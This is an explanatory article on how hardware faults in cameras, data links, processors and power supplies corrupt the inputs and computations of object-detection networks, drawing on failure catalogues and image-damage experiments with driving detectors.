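# Camera, data-link and processor faults in machine vision: how hardware failures corrupt what a neural network sees and computes

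## From light to detection, and where hardware can fail

Hardware faults in machine vision are defects and disturbances in the physical parts that take a picture, carry it to a computer and run a neural network on it. Driver-assistance systems and many robots rely on these parts, often to run an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it (for example, "car" or "pedestrian"). A fault in the camera or data link changes the numbers the detector receives, while a fault in the computer changes the calculations performed on them.

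### One image, from lens to list

The lens focuses light on the image sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of millions of light-sensitive spots called photosites. Each photosite builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. Photosites cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny colour filters, usually the Bayer filter, which repeats a cell of two green filters, one red and one blue. The sensor outputs raw data, which consists of one number per photosite, each for a single colour.

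The image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw data into a colour image. For each photosite, it estimates the two unmeasured colours from neighbouring values (demosaicing). It typically also reduces noise, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. A sensor of 1920 by 1080 photosites produces about 2.1 million raw numbers per frame (one complete image in the camera's stream), and demosaicing increases this to 6.2 million. Two thirds of the numbers in the image are therefore estimates based on neighbouring photosites, so one bad photosite can discolour several pixels.

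A data link, such as a cable, carries the frame as a stream of bits to the computer, which stores it in memory. Software scales the frame to the network's input size. In many systems the processor is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations in parallel. It combines the image with the network's weights, which are numbers set by training that are also stored in memory. Most of this work is multiplication and addition, repeated layer after layer, and the intermediate results are called activations. The last layer outputs a short list of objects, each with a box, a class and a confidence score.

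*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) describes each camera failure as a component, its input and its output, where the input or output can be light, raw, image or none. For example, a broken lens takes in light and passes on (bad) light, while an ISP that does nothing takes in raw data and passes on none. Every failure leads the camera to output either an altered image or no image. The analysis ends at the camera's output and does not cover the link, the memory or the processor.

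### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a value or condition and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour.

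A worn contact in a camera plug is a fault. When the car hits a pothole, the contact opens for half a second and no new frames arrive. The resulting error is that the memory still holds an old image instead of the current one. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb during that half second, the detector leaves her off its list, which is a failure.

A data link that stops delivering frames has already failed, even if the whole system fails only later. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard reference for these terms, describes how the failure of one component reaches the next as an external fault. According to *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), faults early in a robot's perception pipeline also propagate through it.

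But many errors do not affect the output. If the street is empty, an image half a second old produces the same list of detected objects as a fresh one. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error affects the output depends on redundancy, such as a second camera with the same view, and on whether the system uses the wrong value before it is overwritten. A researcher who injects a thousand faults and sees ten wrong outputs has therefore measured how well the system masks faults, but not how often such faults occur.

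Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault stays until somebody repairs or replaces the part. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a processor damaged by overheating. Its example of a transient (passing) fault is a bit in sensor data flipping from 0 to 1, or the reverse, after electromagnetic interference. An intermittent fault, such as the worn plug, comes and goes. Such faults can occur when a component is close to breaking down, according to FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes intermittent chip defects that tend to show only at particular voltages or clock frequencies, so a bench test at other settings may miss them.

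The error can outlive the fault. A disturbance that flips a bit in a stored weight is over at once, but the weight stays wrong until something rewrites it. Chip engineers call such a wrong value a soft error, because the chip itself is undamaged. (Avižienis and colleagues use the term more widely, for errors from intermittent faults in general.)

### Two routes to a wrong output

A hardware fault can corrupt either the input to a sound network or the weights, activations or arithmetic that a network uses to process a sound input. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Hardware faults that matter* and note that researchers have put much more effort into corrupted inputs. The same memory chip can hold both images and weights, so a flipped bit can damage either one, depending on its address.

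Corrupted images and memory faults affect a network's activations differently. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, tested three object detectors and two image classifiers by adding noise, blur or contrast loss to the images and, separately, flipping single bits in memory. Harmful input faults typically changed many activations slightly, while harmful memory faults changed a few by a huge amount. Memory faults can cause such large changes because of how numbers are stored. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, eight bits hold the exponent, and flipping the highest of them turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, whereas a pixel can at most change from black to white.

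Sorted by effect, hardware trouble falls into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel corruption | The frame arrives with wrong values in it | Corrupted input |
| Data loss | The frame is missing, late, incomplete or a repeat of an old one | Corrupted input, or none |
| Wrong calculation | Weights, activations or arithmetic are wrong | Corrupted network |
| Power failure | The supply is absent, too low or too high | Either |

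Power failure differs from the other three because it can cause them. A complete loss of voltage stops every part of the system. Ceccarelli and Secci list electrical overload of the camera twice, once as a cause of an altered image and once as a cause of no image. In the processor, low voltage causes arithmetic errors. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of image-generating networks, explains that signals take longer to pass through the circuit at a lower supply voltage, so some miss the clock tick by which they should have arrived and the chip stores an incorrect result.

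The classes do not show which part has broken. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that sensor damage can corrupt part of an image or lose the whole frame. Different faults can also produce the same symptom. *SUNSET* (2026), a test bed for self-repairing vision software, simulates an unplugged camera, a driver problem, a GPU failure and a GPU that has run out of memory. In all four cases messages stop arriving on a channel, although the faults need different repairs.

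### Wrong answers without a warning

A neural network returns an answer for any array of the right size, even if that array is an entirely black frame or a frame from two seconds ago.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested camera faults on π0.5 and GR00T, two models that turn camera images into movement commands for a robot arm. They replaced one camera's images with black frames, or with repeated copies of a single old frame, while a second camera still worked. The models went on issuing commands. When the wrist camera was frozen, the commands for the first 20 steps pointed almost exactly where they would have with good images (a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 means the same direction), so someone watching only the commands would have seen nothing unusual at first. By steps 50 to 79, the similarity was about zero.

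*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the Open Compute Project, an industry group, classifies the outcomes of hardware faults in data centres. A fault is benign if the output stays correct, and corrected if a protection mechanism repairs the damage. It is a *detected unrecoverable error* (DUE) if a detector flags it but nothing can restore the output. Crashes and hangs usually count as DUEs too. The remaining outcome is *silent data corruption* (SDC), a wrong result with no warning. SDC differs from a "silent failure", which in the older scheme of Avižienis and colleagues means that no output comes at all.

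Silent outcomes are common among the faults that have any effect. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU, gate by gate, and counted about 25,000 SDCs against 28,000 DUEs and hangs. Their test programs were small arithmetic routines, so the near-even split may not hold for a vision network on a car's chip. The outcome also depends on the make of the chip. *BitIR* (2026) reports a benchmark program in which injected faults caused a hard failure on NVIDIA hardware, while on Intel and AMD hardware the program finished with wrong output. *BitIR* calls silent corruption the most dangerous outcome in operation because the application completes. A program that stops is also a hazard in a moving car, but a simple timer can detect the stop and start a fallback.

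Software can catch some calculation errors with little computation by checking for infinity and NaN ("not a number") and halting if either appears. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains how a bit flip can produce them. Infinity appears when activations grow past the largest number the format can hold, and NaN can appear when a flip leaves all eight exponent bits at 1. Both are rare, however. In GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues, they made up 1.01% of the silently corrupted values. Geissler and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of their memory-fault runs, while roughly 1 to 3% of runs ended in silent corruption. They found none after input faults; a black image, for example, produces ordinary numbers throughout the network.

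(The labels shift between studies, and it is easy to be caught out. Tung and colleagues count a NaN in the output as silent corruption, because the hardware raised no alarm. Qutub and colleagues and Geissler and colleagues count it as a DUE, because software could have raised one.)

The worn plug can likewise cause a detected error in one car and a silent one in another, even though the fault is identical. The half-second dropout is detected if the receiver numbers the frames and reports a gap, but silent if it resends the last frame.

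### Average precision, and what it hides

Most experiments on detectors report the damage as a fall in average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100% that combines recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its reports that are right. In the procedure Qutub and colleagues describe, the software ranks all reported boxes for each class of object by confidence and matches them in that order to the true objects, accepting a match if the boxes overlap enough. For AP50, the area that the two boxes share must be at least 50% of the total area they cover. The software then calculates precision and recall after each box in the ranking. AP for the class is the area under the resulting curve, and the overall score is the average over classes.

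In a made-up example, there are four cars, and the detector reports four boxes with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, of which the third is wrong. After the first two boxes, recall is 50% and precision is 100%. After all four, both are 75%. The fourth car is never detected, so it adds nothing to the average precision (AP), which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 69%.

If a hardware fault adds a hundred ghost cars with confidence 0.6, AP stays at 69%, because they all rank below the last correct box and recall does not change. If the fault instead adds a single ghost car with confidence 0.99, AP drops to 48%. A driver would probably consider the hundred ghost cars worse.

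Qutub and colleagues demonstrate the same effect on a simulated set of 100 objects. They also object that AP pools boxes from all images, so one frame full of false objects can lower the score as much as many frames with one false object each. They instead measure the share of tested images that are silently corrupted, meaning that the fault changes the number of false or missed objects in the image and no infinity or NaN occurs. Geissler and colleagues use a stricter version that counts only increases in false or missed objects, so the rates from the two works are not quite comparable.

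### What does not count as a hardware fault

Rain, fog, dirt and deliberate tampering can also ruin images. Possenti and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but cannot handle the situation, such as an undamaged camera in fog. In an attack, someone chooses the most damaging pixels or bits to corrupt, whereas the location of a fault is accidental.

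Researchers use the word "fault" more loosely. Possenti and colleagues apply it to both weather and broken parts, and Ceccarelli and Secci's list of camera failures includes rain, ice and sand as well as dead pixels. It is often impossible to tell from the image whether the hardware failed. A black frame may come from a jammed shutter, as in one of Ceccarelli and Secci's cases, or from a worker's hand in front of the lens, as in one of Suh and colleagues'. The noise that Geissler and colleagues add to their images represents either a dim scene or a noisy sensor circuit.

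Salt air corrodes the lens and the camera body until moisture gets into the circuits and the camera breaks. Possenti and colleagues classify failures by root cause, so they put corrosion under the environment even though the camera itself has to be replaced.

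## Failure analyses: which parts fail and what the image then shows

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic list of how each part of a system can fail, why, and with what effect. Engineers usually do one on paper. They list every known or conceivable failure of each part, with its causes and effects. They then rank the failures by risk, which combines the probability of a failure with the severity of its consequences. Finally, they change the design to address the highest-ranked failures.

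Ceccarelli and Secci analyzed a car's front camera using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), dividing it into five components: lens, camera body, Bayer filter, image sensor and image signal processor (ISP). They also searched the literature for failures they might have overlooked. They listed the failures' causes, effects and known remedies, but did not rank them by risk because they lacked the data to do so credibly.

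Each line of the catalogue gives the component, its input and output, and the effect. A dead pixel, for example, is listed as "(image sensor, light, raw): altered image". Some failures need several lines. Heat has three because it can spoil the optics, make the electronics produce a bad image, or shut the electronics down. The catalogue has 26 failures on 35 lines. Of these lines, 27 end in an altered image and 8 in no image. Six of those eight concern the camera body, which houses the electronics, whereas a damaged lens usually still lets some light through.

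### The camera, part by part

Ten of the 26 failures come from weather, salt, dirt or glare. The other sixteen are faults of the camera itself.

A lens can have moving parts, and these can jam. If the shutter or diaphragm lets in the wrong amount of light, the image may come out anywhere between entirely black and entirely white. Heat can evaporate the lubricant in the focus and zoom mechanisms. A fault in the vibration reduction, which steadies the picture, also leaves the image out of focus. Jolts, or gravel from the tyres of nearby vehicles, can break the glass. The camera then goes on delivering frames as usual, but with a line or a more complicated pattern across them. (Many car cameras have a fixed focus and an electronic shutter, so several of these entries do not apply to them.)

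The main electrical failure that Ceccarelli and Secci list for the camera body is overload, which heats the conductors until electronic parts break. They expect the camera will then most likely deliver nothing. It may also deliver images that are wrong in almost any way, and for those they refer the reader to all the other entries in their list.

A failed Bayer filter gives wrong colours. Ceccarelli and Secci name no physical cause. Their sample image is a grey version of the original, which would be consistent with a completely missing filter, since photosites register only brightness. A filter that had faded in one colour would tint the image instead.

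Three faults arise in the image sensor. A dead pixel is a photosite that no longer responds and leaves a dot in the same place in every frame. One dot will probably not affect a neural network, but many could. Banding covers the image with parallel stripes, which show up most in dark areas. Bright lines appear when a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, damages the photosites. Ceccarelli and Secci consider such damage very rare.

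The ISP has six entries. One is a complete stop, and the other five are single processing steps that fail or only partly work. Most of these expose a flaw already in the raw image. Every lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts (chromatic aberration), and if the ISP does not correct this, objects have coloured fringes, mostly purple. If noise reduction fails, the grain in the raw data remains, and if sharpening fails, edges between light and dark areas are less distinct. Wide-angle lenses make the middle of the scene bulge, so without distortion correction, cars and pedestrians have the wrong proportions. When demosaicing fails, the ISP passes on the raw mosaic, which looks coarse, and greenish because half of the filter is green.

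The boundary between "altered image" and "no image" is less sharp than the notation suggests. Ceccarelli and Secci classify a jammed shutter that produces an all-black frame as an altered image. They classify water in the camera as no image, even though they write that the camera may still take images without any content. They record only an altered image for a failed distortion correction, although they write that it can freeze the image and stall the system. These cases differ a lot for the computer receiving the images, because a black frame arrives on time while a stalled camera sends nothing.

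### Sorting by cause

Possenti and colleagues sort faults by root cause instead of by component, and they cover lidar and radar as well as cameras. They use five categories:

- Hardware faults are physical damage, ageing and electrical malfunctions in the sensor.
- Environmental faults come from outside, as rain and dirt do.
- Calibration faults are errors in the settings or alignment of a sensor, for example when vibration has turned a camera slightly on its bracket.
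- Software faults lie in the sensor's built-in software, including the ISP's, or in the driver that connects it to the computer.
- Synergistic faults are combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses and scatters the light.

The taxonomy comes with an open-source toolkit of 94 routines that simulate the faults in recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Of the camera routines, 15 simulate hardware faults, 13 environmental, 4 calibration, 6 software and 3 synergistic. The user can set the severity, from mild to extreme, and choose a run of consecutive frames to damage. A simulated crack keeps its shape and position throughout the run, while a passing disturbance changes from frame to frame. The toolkit labels each damaged frame with the fault, the affected part, the severity and the random seed. Other teams can use these labels to reproduce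 the damage exactly, and developers of fault detectors can use them to measure how many faults their detectors catch and how quickly.

The 15 hardware routines represent ten different faults, since some faults have variants. Electrical overload, for instance, can black out the frame, corrupt it or spoil part of it. All ten faults are in Ceccarelli and Secci's catalogue, which Possenti and colleagues used as a source, so the agreement between the two lists does not independently confirm that these are the faults cameras develop.

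For cameras, the newer work mostly adds faults in timing and alignment. One routine repeats the last good frame. Another delivers every frame one, two, four or eight frames late. The camera in the examples runs at ten frames per second, so a delay of eight frames is 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres. Frames can also arrive with rows or blocks missing, or cut off partway down. Ceccarelli and Secci's catalogue lists none of these faults.

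Knowing a fault's category helps engineers choose a check for it. Possenti and colleagues suggest comparing sensors to find calibration faults, monitoring each sensor's health to find hardware and environmental faults, and checking timestamps and frame order to find software faults, which often show up as missing, stale or empty frames. The categories also show where a second sensor is of limited help. Software that combines camera and radar is often designed as if the two develop faults independently and otherwise give the same positions for objects. If the camera has shifted on its bracket, each sensor still appears to work normally on its own, but they place the same pedestrian in two different spots.

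The ISP fits badly into this scheme because its faults fall into three categories. An ISP that stops is a hardware fault, failed demosaicing is a software fault and a wrong distortion correction is a calibration fault. Possenti and colleagues also apply the rule about root causes unevenly, classing bright lines from an external laser as a hardware fault but salt corrosion as environmental. The two works also differ on what happens when the ISP stops. According to Ceccarelli and Secci, the camera sends nothing, whereas the toolkit delivers the raw mosaic as an image. A team that tested only with the toolkit would prepare for the raw mosaic but might never test what happens when no image arrives.

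A system on the road has to work in the opposite direction, from the symptom to the cause. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, write this as s = f(a), where a is an anomaly in the sensor data and s is its source. Because one anomaly can have several sources, they consider the data alone usually not enough to identify the right one. (Strictly speaking, f is then not a function at all until somebody adds knowledge about the vehicle.)

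Zhao and colleagues distinguish four sources of failure: faults in other parts of the vehicle, failure to cope with the surroundings, cyber-attacks, and faults or design flaws in the sensor itself. Possenti and colleagues have no category for attacks or for faults elsewhere in the vehicle. Yet a broken shock absorber may cause a working camera to produce a shaky image, and replacing the camera will not fix the problem.

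### The link, the processor and the power supply

The taxonomy ends where the sensor hands over its data, before any neural network runs, so it leaves out the onboard computer. It covers the cable only in part. For lidar, Possenti and colleagues list connectors shaken loose by vibration, which interrupt power or data, but they list no such fault for cameras, which also have connectors. A loose camera connector would have to be classed as one of two software faults, packet loss or a crashed driver, which have the same symptoms but a different cause. Someone relying on that classification would restart the driver without checking the connector.

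For the computer, *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) catalogues failures based on 160 papers and code repositories. Its lowest layer, the infrastructure, has ten kinds of failure. Four concern the processor. Radiation or a change in temperature can flip bits, and a circuit element can get stuck in one state. A GPU can fall "off the bus", losing its connection to the rest of the computer. It can also run out of memory, which comes from too much work and does not require broken hardware. Another four concern the network. Heavy traffic slows the data down, packets get lost, Ethernet ports fail, and so do ports on InfiniBand, a fast network for data centres. In the last two, a whole computer crashes, or computers lose contact with each other and are left with inconsistent information.

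Much of the evidence behind these entries comes from supercomputers and data centres, and some of it doesn't apply to cars. InfiniBand is irrelevant in a car, and inconsistencies between computers matter little if only one handles vision. But a camera that sends frames over Ethernet can lose packets just as a server can, and a lost packet leaves a gap in the frame. Any chip can have flipped bits or stuck circuits. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment with four neural networks on a reconfigurable chip, in which hardware faults sometimes stalled the system and sometimes made its predictions less accurate.

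The power supply gets the least attention. Yu and colleagues mention power disruptions as a problem that AI systems share with ordinary cloud computing, but do not list them among the infrastructure failures. Ceccarelli and Secci consider electrical overload of the camera, but do not list insufficient supply voltage, which can cause arithmetic errors in a processor without stopping it.

The table below combines the hardware faults from these lists with the effects of low voltage. An asterisk means that the published lists do not discuss detection, so the entry is inferred from the symptom.

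| Part | Physical cause | Effect on the data | Can the system notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lens | Jammed shutter or diaphragm | Frames too dark or too bright, up to all black or all white | Easily at the extremes; otherwise it may pass for a change of light* |
| Lens | Gravel or jolts break the glass | A line or pattern in every frame | Possibly, by image processing |
| Lens | Failed focus or vibration reduction | Blur | Uncertain, since a plain scene also has few sharp edges* |
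| Bayer filter | None given | Wrong colours | Probably, if all colour disappears* |
| Image sensor | Dead photosite | A dot in the same place in every frame | Yes, with circuits in the camera that can also correct it |
| Image sensor | Fault in reading out the photosites | Parallel stripes | Possibly, because the pattern is regular* |
| Image sensor | Laser damage | Bright lines | Possibly, because the lines stay in place* |
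| Camera body | Electrical overload | No frames, or frames with almost any flaw | Yes if frames stop; otherwise it depends on the flaw* |
| ISP | One processing step fails | Fringes, noise, softness, distortion or a raw mosaic | Software can measure distortion; slight noise or softness may go unnoticed* |
| ISP | The circuit stops | No frames | Yes |
| Data link | Loose connector or failed port | Frames missing, late or incomplete | Yes, if the receiver checks timestamps and frame order |
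| Processor or memory | Radiation or temperature flips a bit | Wrong pixels, weights or activations | Often not, unless the memory has error checking* |
| Processor | Circuit element stuck in one state | Repeated wrong results, or a stall | A stall, yes; wrong results, often not* |
| Processor | GPU loses its connection to the computer | No detections | Yes, because the results stop* |
| Power supply | Voltage too low | Wrong arithmetic | Only if something monitors the voltage or checks the results* |
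| Power supply | No voltage | No frames, no detections or neither | Yes, if the device that watches has its own supply* |

Detecting a fault does not recover the lost image. An all-black frame is easy to detect but does not show the scene, and the same is true when the ISP stops. Ceccarelli and Secci found known ways to prevent, detect or reduce almost every individual failure on their list, but no approach that handles all of them together.

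### Lists without rates

Ranking failures by risk requires both the probability and the severity of each. If a stopped ISP is a hundred times as harmful as a dead pixel, it ranks first only if it occurs more than once for every hundred dead pixels. Ceccarelli and Secci had no data to settle such comparisons. They fed altered images to object detectors and to a simulated self-driving car, but these experiments measure only severity. They left bright lines and wind damage out of the detector tests because they believed both to be very rare on cars, though they had no data on the rates. They also left out stopped ISPs, electrical overload and water because these failures give no image to test.

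Possenti and colleagues illustrate their camera faults on a single frame from a driving dataset. They did not measure severity and ran no detector on the results. Most of the severity levels are rules of thumb, and nobody has yet compared them with worn or broken sensors. Some details are deliberately unrealistic. The toolkit draws dead pixels as small clusters so that they remain visible, although real ones are typically isolated. It also alters finished colour images, so a simulated dead pixel never passes through demosaicing, where a real one can affect its neighbours. If a detector does worse at "severe" than at "mild", the difference gives some indication of its sensitivity, but not of how well it would work with a ten-year-old camera. Possenti and colleagues advise against using such results as safety figures.

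The combined faults are even more speculative. Possenti and colleagues derived them by pairing entries from the other categories, and three of the resulting routines are for cameras. The ten camera hardware faults alone could form 45 pairs, and neither list includes a way to decide which pairs are worth testing.

Even so, a list without rates can expose a gap in a safety design. Take a timer that raises an alarm when no frame arrives. Judging by Ceccarelli and Secci's catalogue, it can catch at most the 8 lines that end in no image. The other 27 require something that examines the picture, however rare or common each failure is. (It does not follow that 27 out of 35 camera failures on the road alter the image, since one line may describe a weekly nuisance and the next a fault that no driver has ever had.)

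Lists of failures can also expose gaps in testing. Yu and colleagues compared the failures that engineers and researchers had reported with those that existing tools can inject. They found no tool for several of them, including faults in NVLink, a fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs. A team that depends on NVLink can see from this that it needs its own test, even without knowing how often the connection fails.

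## Experiments that alter images: sensor, lens and ISP faults

How much a wrong pixel matters depends on what the ISP and the network do with it. Suppose a red photosite is stuck at its maximum, 255 on a scale from 0 to 255, in a spot where the correct reading would be 55. (Many cameras correct such photosites before demosaicing, but this one has slipped through.)

### One stuck photosite, step by step

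Bilinear demosaicing, the simplest method, fills in a missing colour with the average of the nearest photosites that did measure it. In the Bayer mosaic, the pixels directly to the left and right of a red photosite each lie between two red ones, and so do the pixels directly above and below. Each of these four takes half of its red value from the stuck photosite. The four diagonal neighbours each have red photosites at all four corners, so they take a quarter. The stuck reading is 200 too high, and after demosaicing the red values of nine pixels are too high by these amounts:

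```
 50  100   50
100  200  100
 50  100   50
```

The green and blue values stay correct, so the result is a small reddish blob. The error from a stuck green photosite spreads less because green photosites are twice as common. Each missing green value is the average of four neighbours, so the error reaches only the four adjacent pixels, with a weight of 1/4 in each.

The first layer of most detectors is a convolution. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides over the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. A fault changes each result by the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel, regardless of the rest of the image. A 3 × 3 filter still overlaps the damaged patch when centered one pixel outside it, so the damage grows from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 results. An averaging filter (nine weights of 1/9)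 raises the middle result by 800/9, or about 89, and the corner results by less than 6.

But networks also learn filters that respond to edges. Take one with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each of its three rows, which gives a high result where the right side is brighter than the left. Its results change by:

```
 50  100    0  -100   -50
150  300    0  -300  -150
200  400    0  -400  -200
150  300    0  -300  -150
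 50  100    0  -100   -50
```

The middle column is zero because the patch is symmetrical. The largest change is 400. A real vertical edge where red jumps by 200 would give 600, so a single broken photosite produces two thirds of the response to such an edge, though only over a few pixels and in one colour.

The error's later effect depends on the network and the scene. Most networks set negative results to zero after a convolution, which on an evenly lit road would erase the right half of the pattern. Many then shrink the grid. Keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 block leaves the 400 unchanged, while averaging reduces it. Each further 3 × 3 layer widens the affected area by two positions, so ten more layers widen it to 23 × 23 if nothing shrinks the grid. Each result in a later layer typically combines hundreds of values, most of them correct, which usually dilutes the error. But the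 error can also grow if the weights along its path are large, or change whether the detector reports a borderline box. Researchers can't work out by arithmetic which of these will happen in a trained detector with millions of weights, so they damage images and measure the result.

### Six detectors on damaged road images

After their failure analysis, Ceccarelli and Secci tested how the failures affect six car detectors. They took images from KITTI, a public collection of road scenes recorded from a car driving around Karlsruhe, and wrote software to reproduce each failure's effect on the finished images. Four of the detectors (FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50) use a single camera. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, use a stereo pair, two cameras side by side, and also estimate each car's position in three dimensions. They tested the single-camera detectors on 480 images and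 the stereo detectors on 500, with the fault in only one of the two stereo cameras.

Of the 130 fault settings, 49 represent rain, ice, condensation, dirt and glare. The other 81 represent faults of the camera itself, from a single black pixel to 25 degrees of blur. A detected car counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, which is stricter than the 50% required by AP50. For example, a box 40 pixels wide that is 8 pixels too far to the left fails, and counts as both a missed car and a false detection.

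| Fault | Setting | AP, four single-camera detectors | AP, two stereo detectors (2D boxes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Clean images | 86 to 89% | 90% for both |
| Dead pixels | 1 to 500 black dots, or up to three black lines | At most 4 points lost | At most 4 points lost |
| Banding | Two patterns of dark stripes | At most 4 points lost | At most 4 points lost |
| Scratched lens | 16 patterns | 82 to 87% on average, 60% at worst | 89% on average, 81% at worst |
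| Blur | Each pixel averaged over 10 × 10 pixels | 60% or less | 60% or less |
| Missing colour | Grey image | Below 10% | DSGN lost 3%; Disp R-CNN crashed |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | Weaker, without blur | 23 to 56% | 58% and 80% |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | Stronger, without blur | 7 to 34% | 24% and 68% |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | Stronger, with blur | 1 to 14% | 29% and 38% |

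ResNet50 had the worst result with dead pixels, and its AP fell from 88% to 84% with 500 of them. Banding lowered its AP by the same amount. Noise and missing sharpening reduced AP gradually, and four of the six detectors still reached 70% for 2D boxes at the most extreme sharpness setting.

Small changes in brightness are harmless, but AP dropped drastically towards both ends of the ten settings, which ran from an entirely black image to an almost white one. This is unsurprising for a single camera, since a black frame contains nothing to detect. But the stereo detectors also suffered severely, even though they still had a second, perfect image from which a single-camera detector could have found most of the cars. A second camera therefore provides redundancy only if the software can work with one camera alone.

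All six detectors scored higher under at least one fault setting than on clean images. For the single-camera detectors, these gains were below 0.7 points, which gives a rough idea of how much AP varies by chance. ResNet50's loss of 4 points is well above that, but a half-point difference between two faults is too small to be meaningful.

### Why coloured fringes cost more than dead pixels

Coloured fringes slight enough to overlook remove most of the AP, whereas 500 black dots, which would make a viewer think the camera was broken, lower it by only a few points.

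A KITTI image has about 1240 by 375 pixels, so 500 dead pixels are roughly 0.1% of it. A car that takes up 100 by 60 pixels has about six black dots on it, and everything between them is intact. If the lens instead magnifies red by half a percent more than green and blue, and the ISP does not correct it, the red part of every edge 400 pixels from the image centre is 2 pixels too far out. The two sides of the car then have about 240 wrong pixels, not counting its windows, wheels and lights. These pixels lie on the outlines, which the detector needs to place its box.

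Suppose the first-layer filter from the stuck-pixel example adds up the jump in all three colours, which normally occurs in the same place. If red is displaced by 2 pixels, the filter responds to green and blue in one place and red in another, so its strongest response falls by a third and a second, weaker edge appears alongside. This happens at every edge in that part of the image, always in the same direction, so later layers cannot average it away as they can with scattered dots. Training only on images whose colours line up does not teach a detector to handle this shift.

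Stereo detectors lose almost all their 3D accuracy. DSGN's 3D score fell from 70.8% to 1.2% under the weaker setting without blur, while its 2D score was still 58%. These detectors estimate distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right images. With two cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 30 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If the fault changes the measured shift to 11 pixels, the estimated distance becomes 32.7 metres. For a car 4 metres long, a box placed 2.7 metres too far away overlaps the true one by about 19%, below the required 70%.

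Ceccarelli and Secci produced both strengths of chromatic aberration with an image-effects filter, and it is unclear how they compare with the fringes from a car camera whose correction has failed. The results therefore don't show that chromatic aberration is the most dangerous camera fault on real roads.

### Painted faults and real ones

Like the toolkit of Possenti and colleagues, this experiment paints dead pixels onto finished colour images. A real dead photosite affects one colour in five or nine pixels, while a painted dot removes all three colours from one pixel. On a grey surface, the total change is the same on average. If one pixel's value in one colour counts as one unit, a painted dot removes 3 units, a dead green photosite 2, and a dead red or blue one 4, and half of all photosites are green. The painted version is therefore not obviously too mild, but it has the wrong shape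 and colour and omits any effect of the ISP's sharpening. It also covers only pixels that fail dark, and a photosite stuck at maximum stands out far more against a dark road.

The difference is much larger for a missing row of photosites. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) explains what happens in many commercial cameras when interference corrupts a row on its way out of the sensor. The paper studies deliberate attacks, but the same mechanism applies to accidental interference. The camera detects the bad row with a checksum and discards it, and the rows below move up to fill the gap. Rows of the Bayer mosaic alternate between green with red and green with blue, so from there on the ISP treats red readings as blue and blue readings as red. This produces a strip of wrong colours, which can cause wrong detections. Drawing a one-pixel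 black line to represent a lost row reproduces neither the shift in rows nor the wrong colours.

The test of missing demosaicing has a more basic problem, which is that its images were not realistic raw mosaics. Ceccarelli and Secci replaced every pixel with a cell of four, one holding its blue value, two its green and one its red. This doubles the height and width of the image, whereas a real raw mosaic has as many pixels as the finished picture. It also keeps all three colours of every pixel, whereas a real mosaic records only one. The four single-camera detectors scored 0%, DSGN crashed, and Disp R-CNN performed almost as well as before, scoring 89.5% in 2D and 43.3% in 3D. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute the processing failures to the changed size. A program that reports its boxes in the coordinates of the doubled image would score 0% even if it found every car. The results are therefore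 almost no evidence of how missing demosaicing affects detectors. *Raw or Cooked?* (2023), a study of detectors that work on raw data, reports poor performance when a detector receives raw data without further preparation, so the fault is probably serious, but its severity cannot be judged from the KITTI test.

Something similar may have happened with missing colour. Scores below 10% are surprising, because a grey photograph still shows every car clearly. Converting to grey combines three numbers per pixel into one, and a detector built for colour needs that number copied back into three channels. An image file with only one channel would explain why Disp R-CNN crashed, and perhaps some of the low scores too. Ceccarelli and Secci point out that nobody had trained these detectors with altered colours, which could also explain the low scores. Somebody would have to rerun the test to find out.

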